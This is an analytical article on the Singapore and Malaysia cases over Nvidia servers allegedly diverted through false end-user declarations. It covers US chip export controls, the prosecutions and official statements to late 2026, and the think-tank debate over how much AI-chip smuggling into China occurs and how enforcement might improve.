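# The Singapore and Malaysia Nvidia server cases as tests of chip export controls

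## US chip controls and the Singapore charges of February 2025

On 27 February 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over the purchase of computer servers from American manufacturers. The prosecutors allege that the men lied about who would use the servers, which may have held AI chips (processors for training or running AI models) designed by the US company Nvidia. The servers went to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and the Singapore government said it did not know whether they went anywhere else. In November 2026 a fifth person in the case faced charges, over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The allegations remain unproven.

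The charges drew attention abroad because the servers may have contained advanced AI chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts, and because the charges came a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that in some respects performed as well as American ones. US officials were already asking whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through companies in Singapore. The Singapore broadcaster Channel News Asia then reported that the fraud charges were connected with chips for DeepSeek, but the government did not confirm this.

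### The US controls and the end user

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send certain goods to certain places or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 BIS extended them to the most capable AI chips bound for China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia then designed two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, which fell outside the rule because they exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. BIS brought those under control in autumn 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names companies that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence.

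BIS loosened some of these controls in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, case by case instead of presuming refusal (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). The frauds that prosecutors alleged in early 2025 date from 2023 and 2024, when the stricter policy applied.

The statute governing US chip controls applies to foreigners as well as Americans. It covers exports, transfers within a country, and re-exports, which are shipments of controlled goods from the country that first received them to another. In Washington's view, a Singapore company therefore needs an American licence to send a controlled server on to China. Since October 2023, BIS has also required licences anywhere in the world for certain uses on behalf of companies headquartered in China, so a server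 can require a licence even if it never enters China.

A supplier in Texas or California cannot observe any of this, so it asks the buyer to name the end user, the person or company that will use the goods, and to promise not to pass them on. The answer matters because an exporter's liability depends partly on what it knew. The Congressional Research Service describes a "knowledge" standard of this kind, alongside guidance that obliges exporters to look into warning signs. If a buyer lies convincingly, the goods can leave with complete paperwork. Moving them to a place or user other than the one declared or permitted is called diversion.

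For most of the period in question, a server maker with a believable Singapore customer had much less reason to involve BIS than one with a customer in China. In 2023 the Biden administration extended its restrictions to more than 40 countries that officials thought might serve as conduits to China, including some in Southeast Asia, but left Singapore out, according to Bloomberg's report in The Edge Singapore, *US probing if DeepSeek got Nvidia chips from firms in Singapore*. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for large shipments to Singapore, as to most of the world, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

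Nvidia's sales structure explains why the false statements were allegedly made to server makers. Its report for the quarter to 27 October 2024 lists its direct customers as equipment manufacturers, distributors and system integrators, while cloud companies, other enterprises and public bodies mostly buy through them. Firms such as Dell and Super Micro build the chips into servers and deal with the eventual buyer, so Nvidia is at least one sale removed from whoever fills in the end-user declaration.

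### What Nvidia billed to Singapore and what it shipped there

Singapore stood out in Nvidia's accounts before the police arrested anyone. In one quarter, the company booked US$7.7 billion of its US$35.1 billion revenue, about 22%, to customers with billing addresses in Singapore. That was more than it booked to China and nearly three times the Singapore figure of a year earlier. Annual revenue from Singapore rose from US$2.3 billion to US$23.7 billion in two financial years, according to *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling* (Lim, 2025).

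John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the US House of Representatives' China committee, cited the 22% figure in a letter to the national security adviser. They used it to argue for strict licensing for countries like Singapore unless those countries cracked down on shipments passing through to China. The letter appears in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025).

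Nvidia responded that its filings record where it sends the bill. Many customers use entities in Singapore to buy products destined for "the US and the West", a spokesperson said in The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs and Singapore laws* (2025). The quarterly report describes shipments to Singapore as "insignificant". Tan See Leng, Singapore's Second Minister for Trade and Industry, told Parliament on 18 February that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's overall revenue and went mainly to major enterprises and the government (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). He confirmed in follow-up answers that this figure covered the same quarter as the 22%, and that the rest of the billed revenue involved no shipment into Singapore (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Transcript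 of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*, 2025). Global companies commonly centralise their billing in a hub. Nvidia's own figure for the full financial year was slightly higher, at about 2%.

This is a good reply to anyone who read the accounts as showing that a fifth of Nvidia's chips passed through Singapore, but a much weaker one to the suspicion that some diverted chips did. One per cent of that quarter's revenue is still about US$350 million. If Nvidia bills and delivers chips to a server maker elsewhere, which then sends the finished machines to Singapore, Nvidia's accounts may not show any billing or delivery there. The servers in the fraud case came from Dell and Super Micro, so the billing and delivery figures that ministers and congressmen were arguing about may not have included them.

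### Why the prosecutors used fraud law

Singapore has its own export control statute, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. Its control list follows four multilateral regimes, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which deal mainly with weapons and equipment that could have military uses. The US chip rules are unilateral, and Tan told Parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. In the same session, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan explained that some 200 countries could each issue export measures, and that Singapore did not accept a duty to police them all.

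Both ministers nevertheless said that companies must take into account foreign rules that apply to them, and that Singapore would act against deception. Balakrishnan put the onus on the company and said the government would not tolerate conduct such as evasion and false declarations. Singapore Customs repeated the expectation to traders in a circular of 4 April 2025, according to Chambers and Partners' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025).

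A prosecutor in Singapore thus cannot charge someone with breaking US export controls alone, but can charge them with lying while doing so. The relevant provision is section 424B of the Penal Code, which covers fraud in connection with contracts for goods and services and came into force on 28 July 2023. According to Rajah & Tann Asia (2023), the government delayed bringing it into force until private individuals had a way to recover smaller losses, such as those from e-commerce transactions. Under the text that LawPlayer reproduces, a person commits the offence by making a false representation fraudulently or dishonestly, whether or not the falsehood was material, and faces up to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both. The offence depends on the intent and acts of the accused and does not require an identifiable victim, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Amendments to Penal Code introduced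 by Criminal Law Reform Act*.

The charges identify the suppliers as victims. The offence is broad, so the prosecution has to show only that the accused dishonestly or fraudulently made a false representation about the end user. Nobody has suggested that Dell or Super Micro went unpaid, and on the wording of the offence that should not matter. Nor should the prosecution have to show that the servers held controlled chips or reached China. A conviction would therefore not establish where the chips are, which is the question that most interests Washington.

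### From DeepSeek's launch to the hearing of 13 March

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and US technology stocks lost about US$1 trillion in value. The company had written in a paper that it trained an earlier model, V3, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had made for China before BIS restricted their export. Howard Lutnick, then President Trump's nominee for Commerce Secretary, was unconvinced and told senators on 29 January that DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia chips and found ways around the rules. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House and the FBI were trying to establish whether DeepSeek had used intermediaries in Singapore. Reuters reported a Commerce Department inquiry the same day, according to The Diplomat's *Is China's DeepSeek Using Smuggled AI Chips From Singapore?* (2025). Both news agencies relied on unnamed sources, and neither reported any findings.

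The government said the Singapore police case started separately, with an anonymous tip-off about the servers. On 26 February police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized documents and electronic records. The Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025) puts the number of individuals and companies under investigation at 22 as well. Customs was also investigating possible offences under customs and import-export laws.

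The next day prosecutors charged three of the nine. Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, both Singaporeans, were chief executive and chief operating officer of Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore technology company. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national. According to court papers quoted by Reuters in The Star's *Three charged with fraud that media linked to Nvidia chips*, Wei and Woon conspired in 2024 to defraud a server supplier by falsely stating that the goods would go only to the authorised end users. Li allegedly defrauded a supplier in 2023 by claiming that a Singapore-registered company, Luxuriate Your Life, would be the end user.

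K. Shanmugam, minister for home affairs and for law, held a press conference on 3 March, recorded in full in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). He named Dell and Super Micro as the suppliers and said that the tip-off had not come from any government and that the United States had made no request in the matter. When a reporter asked to whom the men had lied, he said that customs-related documents may have misstated the servers' ultimate destination, in which case Singapore's own agencies "would have been defrauded". This differed somewhat from the charges, which name only the suppliers as the parties deceived. Shanmugam warned that the information was preliminary and that the final charges might take another form.

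On 6 March prosecutors amended the first charge against Wei and Woon to name Dell and added a second concerning Super Micro, so that each man faced one fraud charge for each supplier he had allegedly misled, according to The Star's *Singapore adds charges against men suspected of server fraud*. They also charged Li, who already faced a fraud charge concerning Super Micro, under the Computer Misuse Act with using a corporate bank account without authority to make and receive transfers for Luxuriate Your Life. Chua (2025) reports in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* that investigators had seized 42 phones and computers, were tracing money and were seeking help from police abroad. Li's lawyer, Wendell Wong, objected to a further eight days in custody, arguing that the foreign inquiries did not involve his client. The prosecution answered that Li might collude with others or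 contaminate evidence, and the judge sided with the prosecution.

On 13 March, prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, the figure most headlines carried. Devaraj (2025), in *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*, reports that about US$250 million relates to the cases of Wei and Woon together and US$140 million to Li's. These sums are the prosecution's estimate of the value of the transactions, not the suppliers' losses or the price of the chips alone. Prosecutors also said they believed that Wei had received an eight-figure dividend and Woon a seven-figure bonus from a company in the case. Wei's lawyer, Shashi Nathan, said he wanted proof of the value attributed to his client, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore prosecutors say US servers fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). The court offered bail of S$1 million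 to Li, S$800,000 to Wei and S$600,000 to Woon, and adjourned the case to 2 May. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that prosecutors have since revised the fraud charges to cover November 2023 to February 2025 and to include a third supplier, Asus.

### Allegations, official knowledge and the DeepSeek report

The charge sheets' claims about the defendants' conduct are allegations, and they concern what the defendants told other companies. The claim that made the case famous, a link to DeepSeek, has a much weaker basis. Channel News Asia said it "understood" that the cases were linked to the movement of Nvidia chips from Singapore for DeepSeek's use, but did not identify its source. Other outlets repeated the report with attribution but added no evidence. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained any export-controlled products from Singapore, though Nvidia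 has an obvious interest in that being true. DeepSeek and its parent company say they acquired their A100 and H800 chips before the US cut off access to each. A US inquiry into DeepSeek and Singapore intermediaries makes a connection worth investigating, but does not show that these servers were for DeepSeek.

Shanmugam's own statements were more limited than much of the coverage. He stated as fact that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. He said the authorities "assessed" that the servers may contain Nvidia chips, and items subject to US export controls, and that he could not put it more strongly. Over the following days, the Straits Times reported this as "likely" or "most likely". Shanmugam had no precise number of servers when asked. Asked about China and DeepSeek, he said there was some basis to assume that the servers had perhaps gone elsewhere from Malaysia, but declined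 to speculate further. He said Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders", so it had asked the United States for documents from the suppliers' side and Malaysia for information on where the servers went.

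## How Malaysia responded and how the prosecution grew, to December 2026

By March 2025 Singapore had traced the servers as far as Malaysia and asked the Malaysian authorities where the servers went next. The Royal Malaysia Police opened their own inquiry in April. The inquiry concerns US allegations that people obtained AI chips illicitly and diverted them through Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). Police are investigating whether the country served as a transit hub and whether local companies acted as proxies.

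The police are investigating under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export control law, alongside Customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) is the lead agency. According to AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026), nineteen months into the inquiry the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, called the evidence-gathering complex and "layered" but did not say whether police had found anything to support the allegations. No charges in Malaysia had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

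### A permit to leave Malaysia, but none to enter

In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for American AI chips leaving the country. MITI issues the permit under the Strategic Trade Act, and it covers the export, re-export, transhipment and transit of high-performance American chips, according to a ministry statement of 13 November 2026 reported in AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The rule therefore applies to chips that only change ships in a Malaysian port as well as to servers that have been used in a Malaysian data centre.

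On paper, the permit requirement covers the onward journey that Singapore's police suspect. But it probably came too late for the servers in the Singapore fraud charges, which concern statements to suppliers between November 2023 and February 2025. Any server that passed quickly through Malaysia would have left before the requirement existed. The Customs Act 1967, which makes it a serious offence to give Customs false information about goods, may be more useful for such shipments.

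The larger weakness is on the import side, where Malaysia requires no permit or licence for AI chips. Malaysian rules also do not require data centres to disclose their end users, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). A smuggler will not apply for an export permit, so Customs has to intercept the shipment or notice afterwards that chips are missing. To notice that, officials need to know which chips arrived and who was supposed to have them, information that an import licence would have provided.

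The permit also does not cover remote use. A company in China can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia while the chips stay at the location given in the paperwork. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. According to Teoh, Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. Nvidia sets these requirements as commercial terms, and it has an obvious interest in its partners continuing to buy from it.

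Malaysia stood to lose a lot of business from stricter rules. Approved data centre investment rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, when it made up 43.9% of all approved investment in the country. Requiring a licence for every chip import would have affected all of these projects, while requiring one for exports affects hardly any, since data centres normally have no reason to send their chips abroad.

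### The Singapore charges of 2026

The Singapore case began with three men and transactions that prosecutors valued at US$390 million. During 2026, prosecutors added two people and six companies.

| Date | New defendants | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Jenny Lim, chief financial officer of the Aperia Group | Fraud |
| July 2026 | Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II), together the Aperia Group; Luxuriate Your Life | Fraud by false representation. Prosecutors also brought fraud and money-laundering charges against Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Lim, and charges of fraud and fraudulent trading against Li Ming |
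| November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe; Superphi; NJ Global Financial | 41 charges against Shi, for allegedly consenting to money laundering by the two companies, over 917 servers |

The main allegation is that Wei, Woon and Lim conspired to tell three suppliers, Dell, Super Micro and Asus, that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user of the servers. Aperia International faces five counts of fraud, Aperia Cloud Services (II) two and A-Speed Infotech one. The allegation against Li concerns two occasions in November 2023. According to Chua, police say that Li falsely presented himself to Super Micro as an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and falsely claimed that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others. Many legitimate cloud companies lease out servers, so the description alone would have given Super Micro little reason for suspicion.

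Wei is accused of laundering money by spending more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds on a house between July and October 2024, according to Alkhatib's *Nvidia chips case: Man charged with fraud* (2026). Lim and Woon each face a money-laundering charge over about S$1.2 million that reached their personal bank accounts, of which prosecutors say about S$1 million came from crime. Nearly all of the S$56 million in seized assets reported in headlines is the house, which police value at about S$55 million and have barred Wei from selling. The rest is about S$1 million that police seized from bank accounts.

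The November charges extend the case to the next buyers in the chain. Shi, who was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, faces 41 charges. Police allege that the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the benefits of Aperia International's fraud. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes the offence as consenting to money laundering by the two companies. Each charge carries up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both.

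On this theory the servers are the proceeds of crime, so prosecutors can pursue a buyer who never told Dell or Super Micro anything. The theory also makes the new charges depend on the old ones, because if the court finds that Aperia International did not defraud its suppliers, it is hard to see what proceeds Shi could have helped to launder.

The figure of 917 gave the public its first idea of the scale of the alleged trade in servers. It counts only what Aperia International allegedly sold to these two companies and does not show where the servers are now. It may matter more as evidence about the declarations. "End user" can be ambiguous for a cloud company, which owns the machines while its customers use them, but a company that resells servers is not their end user in either sense. Proof of these sales would therefore help the prosecution with its original charges, if it can also show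 what Aperia told the suppliers about the same machines.

Wei and the three Aperia companies contest all the charges. Their lawyers, from the Singapore firm WongPartnership, said in July that the case concerned commercial transactions with suppliers and customers in the United States and elsewhere, which had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions. They asked the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux". The US rules changed repeatedly in those years, which could support an argument that the defendants were honestly confused about what a declaration required. It would be a weaker answer to an allegation that they knew who would use the servers and named someone else.

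Hess (2026), in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*, reports that Wei pleaded not guilty and says the servers were rerouted to China. The charges, as police have described them, do not include rerouting to China. The court scheduled Wei's and the Aperia companies' pre-trial conferences for 14 August 2026. No trial appears to have begun by early December.

### Singapore's tracing problem and the Megaspeed inquiry

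The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), published on 12 November, gives the most detailed official account of why the servers' final destination remains unknown. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company whose Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres there. Singapore police and Customs began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, as part of the same inquiry that led to the first fraud charges, but they have not charged the company.

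The ministry said that companies under investigation bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and that the servers did not enter the Singapore market. Police wanted to know whether someone then sent them on from Malaysia, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore. To check the declarations, police needed to compare them with records in the countries the servers came from and the countries where they ended up, so Singapore asked for information from "the US and other destination jurisdictions".

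The ministry says Super Micro, whose records police considered relevant, "provided limited cooperation". On 7 July 2025, Singapore's police and Attorney-General's Chambers asked US authorities for help securing the company's cooperation. Police have repeated the request to the US Department of Justice and the FBI several times since September 2025, but by November 2026 they had received "limited information or assistance in respect of the company".

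This is Singapore's account, and the ministry published it in a week when Singapore had good reason to show that it had not been idle. But it gives dates and names the agencies, so Washington could easily contradict it. US prosecutors have also brought their own criminal case over Super Micro servers, and agencies building a case are often slow to share evidence. Whatever the reason, the complaint is awkward for the United States, which has pressed other governments to find diverted chips, and for Super Micro, because Singapore's prosecutors treat the company as a victim and victims are normally expected to help.

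The two governments were also slow to discover that they were interested in the same company. On 24 June 2025, BIS, the US export control agency, carried out a voluntary post-shipment verification (a check on goods after delivery) at Megaspeed, with Alice Huang, then the company's chief executive, present. The ministry says this was how Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed, four months after its own investigation began. It does not report what the inspectors found. Singapore police interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport to make sure she remained available, because she did not live in Singapore.

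In February 2026 police and the Attorney-General's Chambers found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed any offence relating to the possibly inaccurate declarations. But police assessed that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They issued her a stern warning, returned her passport on 26 February and barred her from coming back. She left the same day.

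This finding applies only to Huang and does not clear Megaspeed. Police are still investigating the company and six other individuals, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. The ministry mentions the missing American records and the lack of evidence against Huang in consecutive paragraphs, but it does not say that one explains the other. The statement shows that, after 21 months, Singapore could not say publicly whether the servers had left Malaysia.

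### Malaysia's statements of November and December 2026

Nvidia's chief executive resigned on 12 November 2026, and coverage of the resignation drew wide attention to Megaspeed, until then a fairly obscure customer. Malaysian ministers had to explain what they knew about Speedmatrix. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled. YTL Power, whose parent company is one of Nvidia's cloud partners in the country, lost about an eighth of its market value within days.

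On 10 November Johari Abdul Ghani, the MITI minister, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry qualified his statement. It said that it had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but that such visits were routine and "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared" (Tan, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, 2026). MITI added that Speedmatrix had brought its own servers and AI chips into Malaysia, and that the ministry was working with Customs to determine whether any had since left. Johari now offered to facilitate any formal request to investigate the company (The Star, *Malaysia open to formal request to probe Speedmatrix, says Johari*, 2026).

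Also on 13 November, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that chips linked to Megaspeed had left Malaysia. He added that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request, but that Malaysia would collaborate. The home minister then revealed the police inquiry that had been open since April 2025.

These statements are hard to reconcile. Saifuddin said that the United States had raised its complaint through MITI, that MITI led the inquiry and that police had kept the ministry informed. So when Johari said that there was neither credible evidence nor a foreign request, his own ministry had been leading an investigation into an American complaint for a year and a half. The two accounts are compatible if the police were examining diversion in general and had never looked at Speedmatrix, or if a complaint does not count as a formal request. But Johari's remark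 alone would have given the wrong idea of how much Malaysia was already investigating.

Anwar's remark fits poorly with Singapore's account as well. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information about the servers. In its November statement, Singapore referred to requests to "destination jurisdictions" without naming Malaysia, and complained only about the Americans. The word "formal" may explain the difference, since police forces often ask each other for help outside the official channels for legal assistance between governments. Anwar may also have been speaking only of Megaspeed, while Shanmugam was speaking of the wider case. If Singapore made no formal request in 20 months, that is surprising, given how much its investigation depended on what happened in Malaysia.

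The claim that there was no indication of chips leaving deserves little weight, because MITI announced on the same day that it was still trying to find out. On 19 November the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would review whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into or routed through the country, and whether the shipments had complied with Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Until it completed that review, the government might not have seen any sign of re-exports even if they had taken place.

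By then the US had tightened its own rules for chips bound for Malaysia and had blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates. Malaysia asked US officials to clarify the licensing requirements and said it would pass them on to all 117 approved data centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). On 30 November Johari warned data centre operators to avoid the seven companies and urged Nvidia to be more open about who buys its chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026). About 55 of the 117 data centres were already operating.

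The next day he told parliament that the Americans could hardly expect Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and that he had asked Washington for a list (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). He wanted it to name both the companies and the data centre operators bringing in Nvidia chips (The Star's *US must list Nvidia chip importers in M'sia* (2026)). Anwar said separately that Malaysia would not accept conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing and producing chips there.

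Johari's complaint is fair, but Malaysia could already have had at least part of such a list. In July 2025 it chose to license exports but not imports, and it could require importers to register without anyone's permission. His ministry also knew enough about Speedmatrix to say it had imported its own servers and chips. Malaysia lacks a complete record, and Washington may not have one either for the years before its new rules. Many of the names would have to come from the server makers that Nvidia supplies, such as Super Micro, whose records Singapore's police have been seeking since at least July 2025.

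## The argument over enforcement and the US rules of November 2026

Well before Malaysia asked Washington who was importing Nvidia chips, analysts were citing the Singapore case in a wider argument over whether chip controls can work. Most accept that chips reach China despite the controls. They disagree about whether better enforcement would stop this and how much stopping it would slow Chinese AI.

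### First readings of the case, in 2025

*Chipping away at controls*, a 2025 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the case "has drawn attention to the risks involved in an open economy". The risks it describes come mainly from company law. Singapore gives foreign investors extensive secrecy, the public cannot see its register of nominee shareholders (people who hold shares for someone else), and an owner can add more secrecy through the Cayman Islands. An American supplier that sees a Singapore company's name on an end-user declaration may therefore learn little about who is behind the company. But the same openness attracts legitimate business, so ending this secrecy would do Singapore some harm.

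Prosecutors allege that Aperia's executives falsely named an Aperia company as the end user. Disclosing Aperia's ownership would not necessarily have exposed the alleged fraud, because a supplier who knew the owners could still have believed the executives' claim.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) makes the fullest case that smugglers get chips past the controls but that the controls can be repaired. Erich Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Tim Fist at the Institute for Progress. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published their paper in June 2025. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the number could be between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

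They estimated this figure by splitting two smuggling routes into factors, such as the number of sellers and how many chips each sold in a year, and taking values for each factor from public reports. They then combined the two routes, weighting each by probability. Most of the evidence came from journalists. The authors also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips or servers, some of which they think were fake or for counterfeit goods. Their median estimate was that smuggled chips made up 10% of the AI training computing power China acquired that year, with a range from 1% to 40%.

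The paper's summary cites the Singapore case as evidence of large-scale smuggling, stating that "Singapore authorities arrested three individuals suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million." A later passage dates the arrests to January 2025 and says they were "for misrepresenting the ultimate destination" of servers containing Nvidia chips. The month is wrong, and the passage is more definite about the destination and the chips than the charges or the Singapore government have been. If proven, the charges would show that a buyer could get servers from American suppliers with a false declaration, but they would not increase the number of chips confirmed to be in China.

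Grunewald and Fist make a weaker argument from Nvidia's accounts. Singapore provided 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, while South-East Asia had produced only 300 AI start-ups since 2013, fewer than Germany. They conclude that a "reasonable share" of the chips was meant for China. The Lowy commentary repeats Nvidia's earlier reply that the company billed these sales to Singapore but shipped little there. A count of local start-ups also excludes American companies that buy through a Singapore office. The estimate of 140,000 chips relies mainly on the reports about sellers, so this mistake does not undermine it.

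The paper attributes the leakage to weak incentives and a small enforcement agency. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so they gain little by finding out where their chips end up. BIS spent about US$55 million on export enforcement in 2024 and had one officer covering all of South-East Asia and Australasia. The paper also describes a case reported by the news site The Information, in which a Malaysian broker allegedly helped a Chinese buyer set up a local shell company and rented data centre space so that any Nvidia inspectors would find the chips in place. The chips went to China some weeks later.

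Grunewald and Fist propose six remedies:

- stricter customer checks by chip companies and distributors
- a duty to notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership
- software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China
- more intelligence work on smuggling
- rewards for whistleblowers, and a right for private individuals to sue violators
- a BIS budget of US$313 million, up from US$191 million

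The Singapore case gives some support to two of these. It began with an anonymous tip-off, and rewards are meant to encourage more of them. A duty to report changes of ownership would have covered the 41 transactions in which Aperia International allegedly sold 917 servers. A dishonest seller might have reported nothing, but BIS could then have penalised it for failing to report, without having to prove where the servers went.

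### The Super Micro indictment and the problem of scale

On 19 March 2026 US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that he and colleagues diverted servers with Nvidia chips to China in 2024 and 2025, through Taiwan and South-East Asian countries including Malaysia. *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British research institute BISI, reports that the group allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits.

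The servers in the US case were worth about US$2.5 billion, more than six times the US$390 million in the Singapore case. But the US figure covers all the servers that allegedly went to one intermediary company. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the indictment alleges that most of these servers went to China, but it specifies only US$510 million worth as having reached the country, in April and May 2025.

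The indictment also weakens the case for relying on suppliers' own checks. Stricter checks help when a customer deceives the supplier, as Singapore's prosecutors allege, but much less when people inside the supplier arrange the diversion, as US prosecutors allege. A second US case that month looked more like Singapore's. BISI reports that authorities arrested three people who had ordered 750 servers, worth about US$170 million, and had allegedly signed certificates falsely stating that the equipment was not going to China.

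The Singapore case is harder to express in chips. Grunewald and Fist say AI servers typically hold eight chips each. At that rate, the 917 servers in the November charges would hold 7,336 chips, though reports of the charges do not confirm the number per server. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, lists about 10,000 Nvidia H100s for Aperia and about 5,600 for Li Ming. Both figures work out to US$25,000 a chip, which suggests that Epoch calculated them from the value of the transactions.

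Epoch's list is part of a newer estimate of all smuggling to China, published on 29 April 2026. The estimate is in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's computing capacity as a number of H100s. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even if every chip attributed to Aperia and Li reached China, they would make up only about 2.4% of the central figure.

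### Why counting cases does not give the rate

Prosecutions can support either side of this argument. If the Singapore allegations are true, servers got past US export controls on false declarations, and another country's police then noticed. The US government presents its prosecutions as successes, but a critic can treat the same cases as evidence that the controls leak. An increase in cases next year could mean more smuggling or better policing.

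The rate of diversion can't be known without knowing how much went undetected. The publicly alleged cases that Epoch counts add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If all the allegations were true and covered 80% of the trade, the total would be about 350,000. If they covered 10%, it would be 2.8 million. Epoch considers detection rates across this range plausible, with a median of 25%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It then makes deductions for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, which brings this half of its estimate to about 530,000.

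The other half starts from the black market in China. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each one handles, adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and gets about 700,000. The two methods differ but give similar numbers, which is some reassurance. However, Epoch took much of the second method from the CNAS paper, and the newsletter ChinaTalk also built on that paper for its own estimate of 452,000, so the agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it appears.

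Two cases, the Super Micro indictment and Megaspeed, also account for nearly nine-tenths of the list's total. Epoch's figure for Megaspeed comes from Bloomberg's reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing chips may be in China or somewhere the inventory did not cover, and Epoch's range for Megaspeed starts at zero.

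### Chatham House and the Lee Kuan Yew School

On the same day as Epoch's estimate, the London think tank Chatham House drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the leakage. Its paper *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because high demand makes them hard to enforce. It says Malaysia and Singapore "have allegedly been utilized as grey markets for China", but it does not discuss the fraud charges or give any figures. It gives more weight to the claim that developers can improve AI through better algorithms as well as more chips, with DeepSeek as its main example. It adds that countries also compete on how quickly they put AI to use, which often does not require the best chips.

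Grunewald and Fist had answered the point about DeepSeek a year earlier. They argued that the controls had not had time to work, because the H800s DeepSeek bought before the 2023 ban were only 10% to 30% less powerful than the chips available elsewhere. They also quoted DeepSeek's founder, who said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

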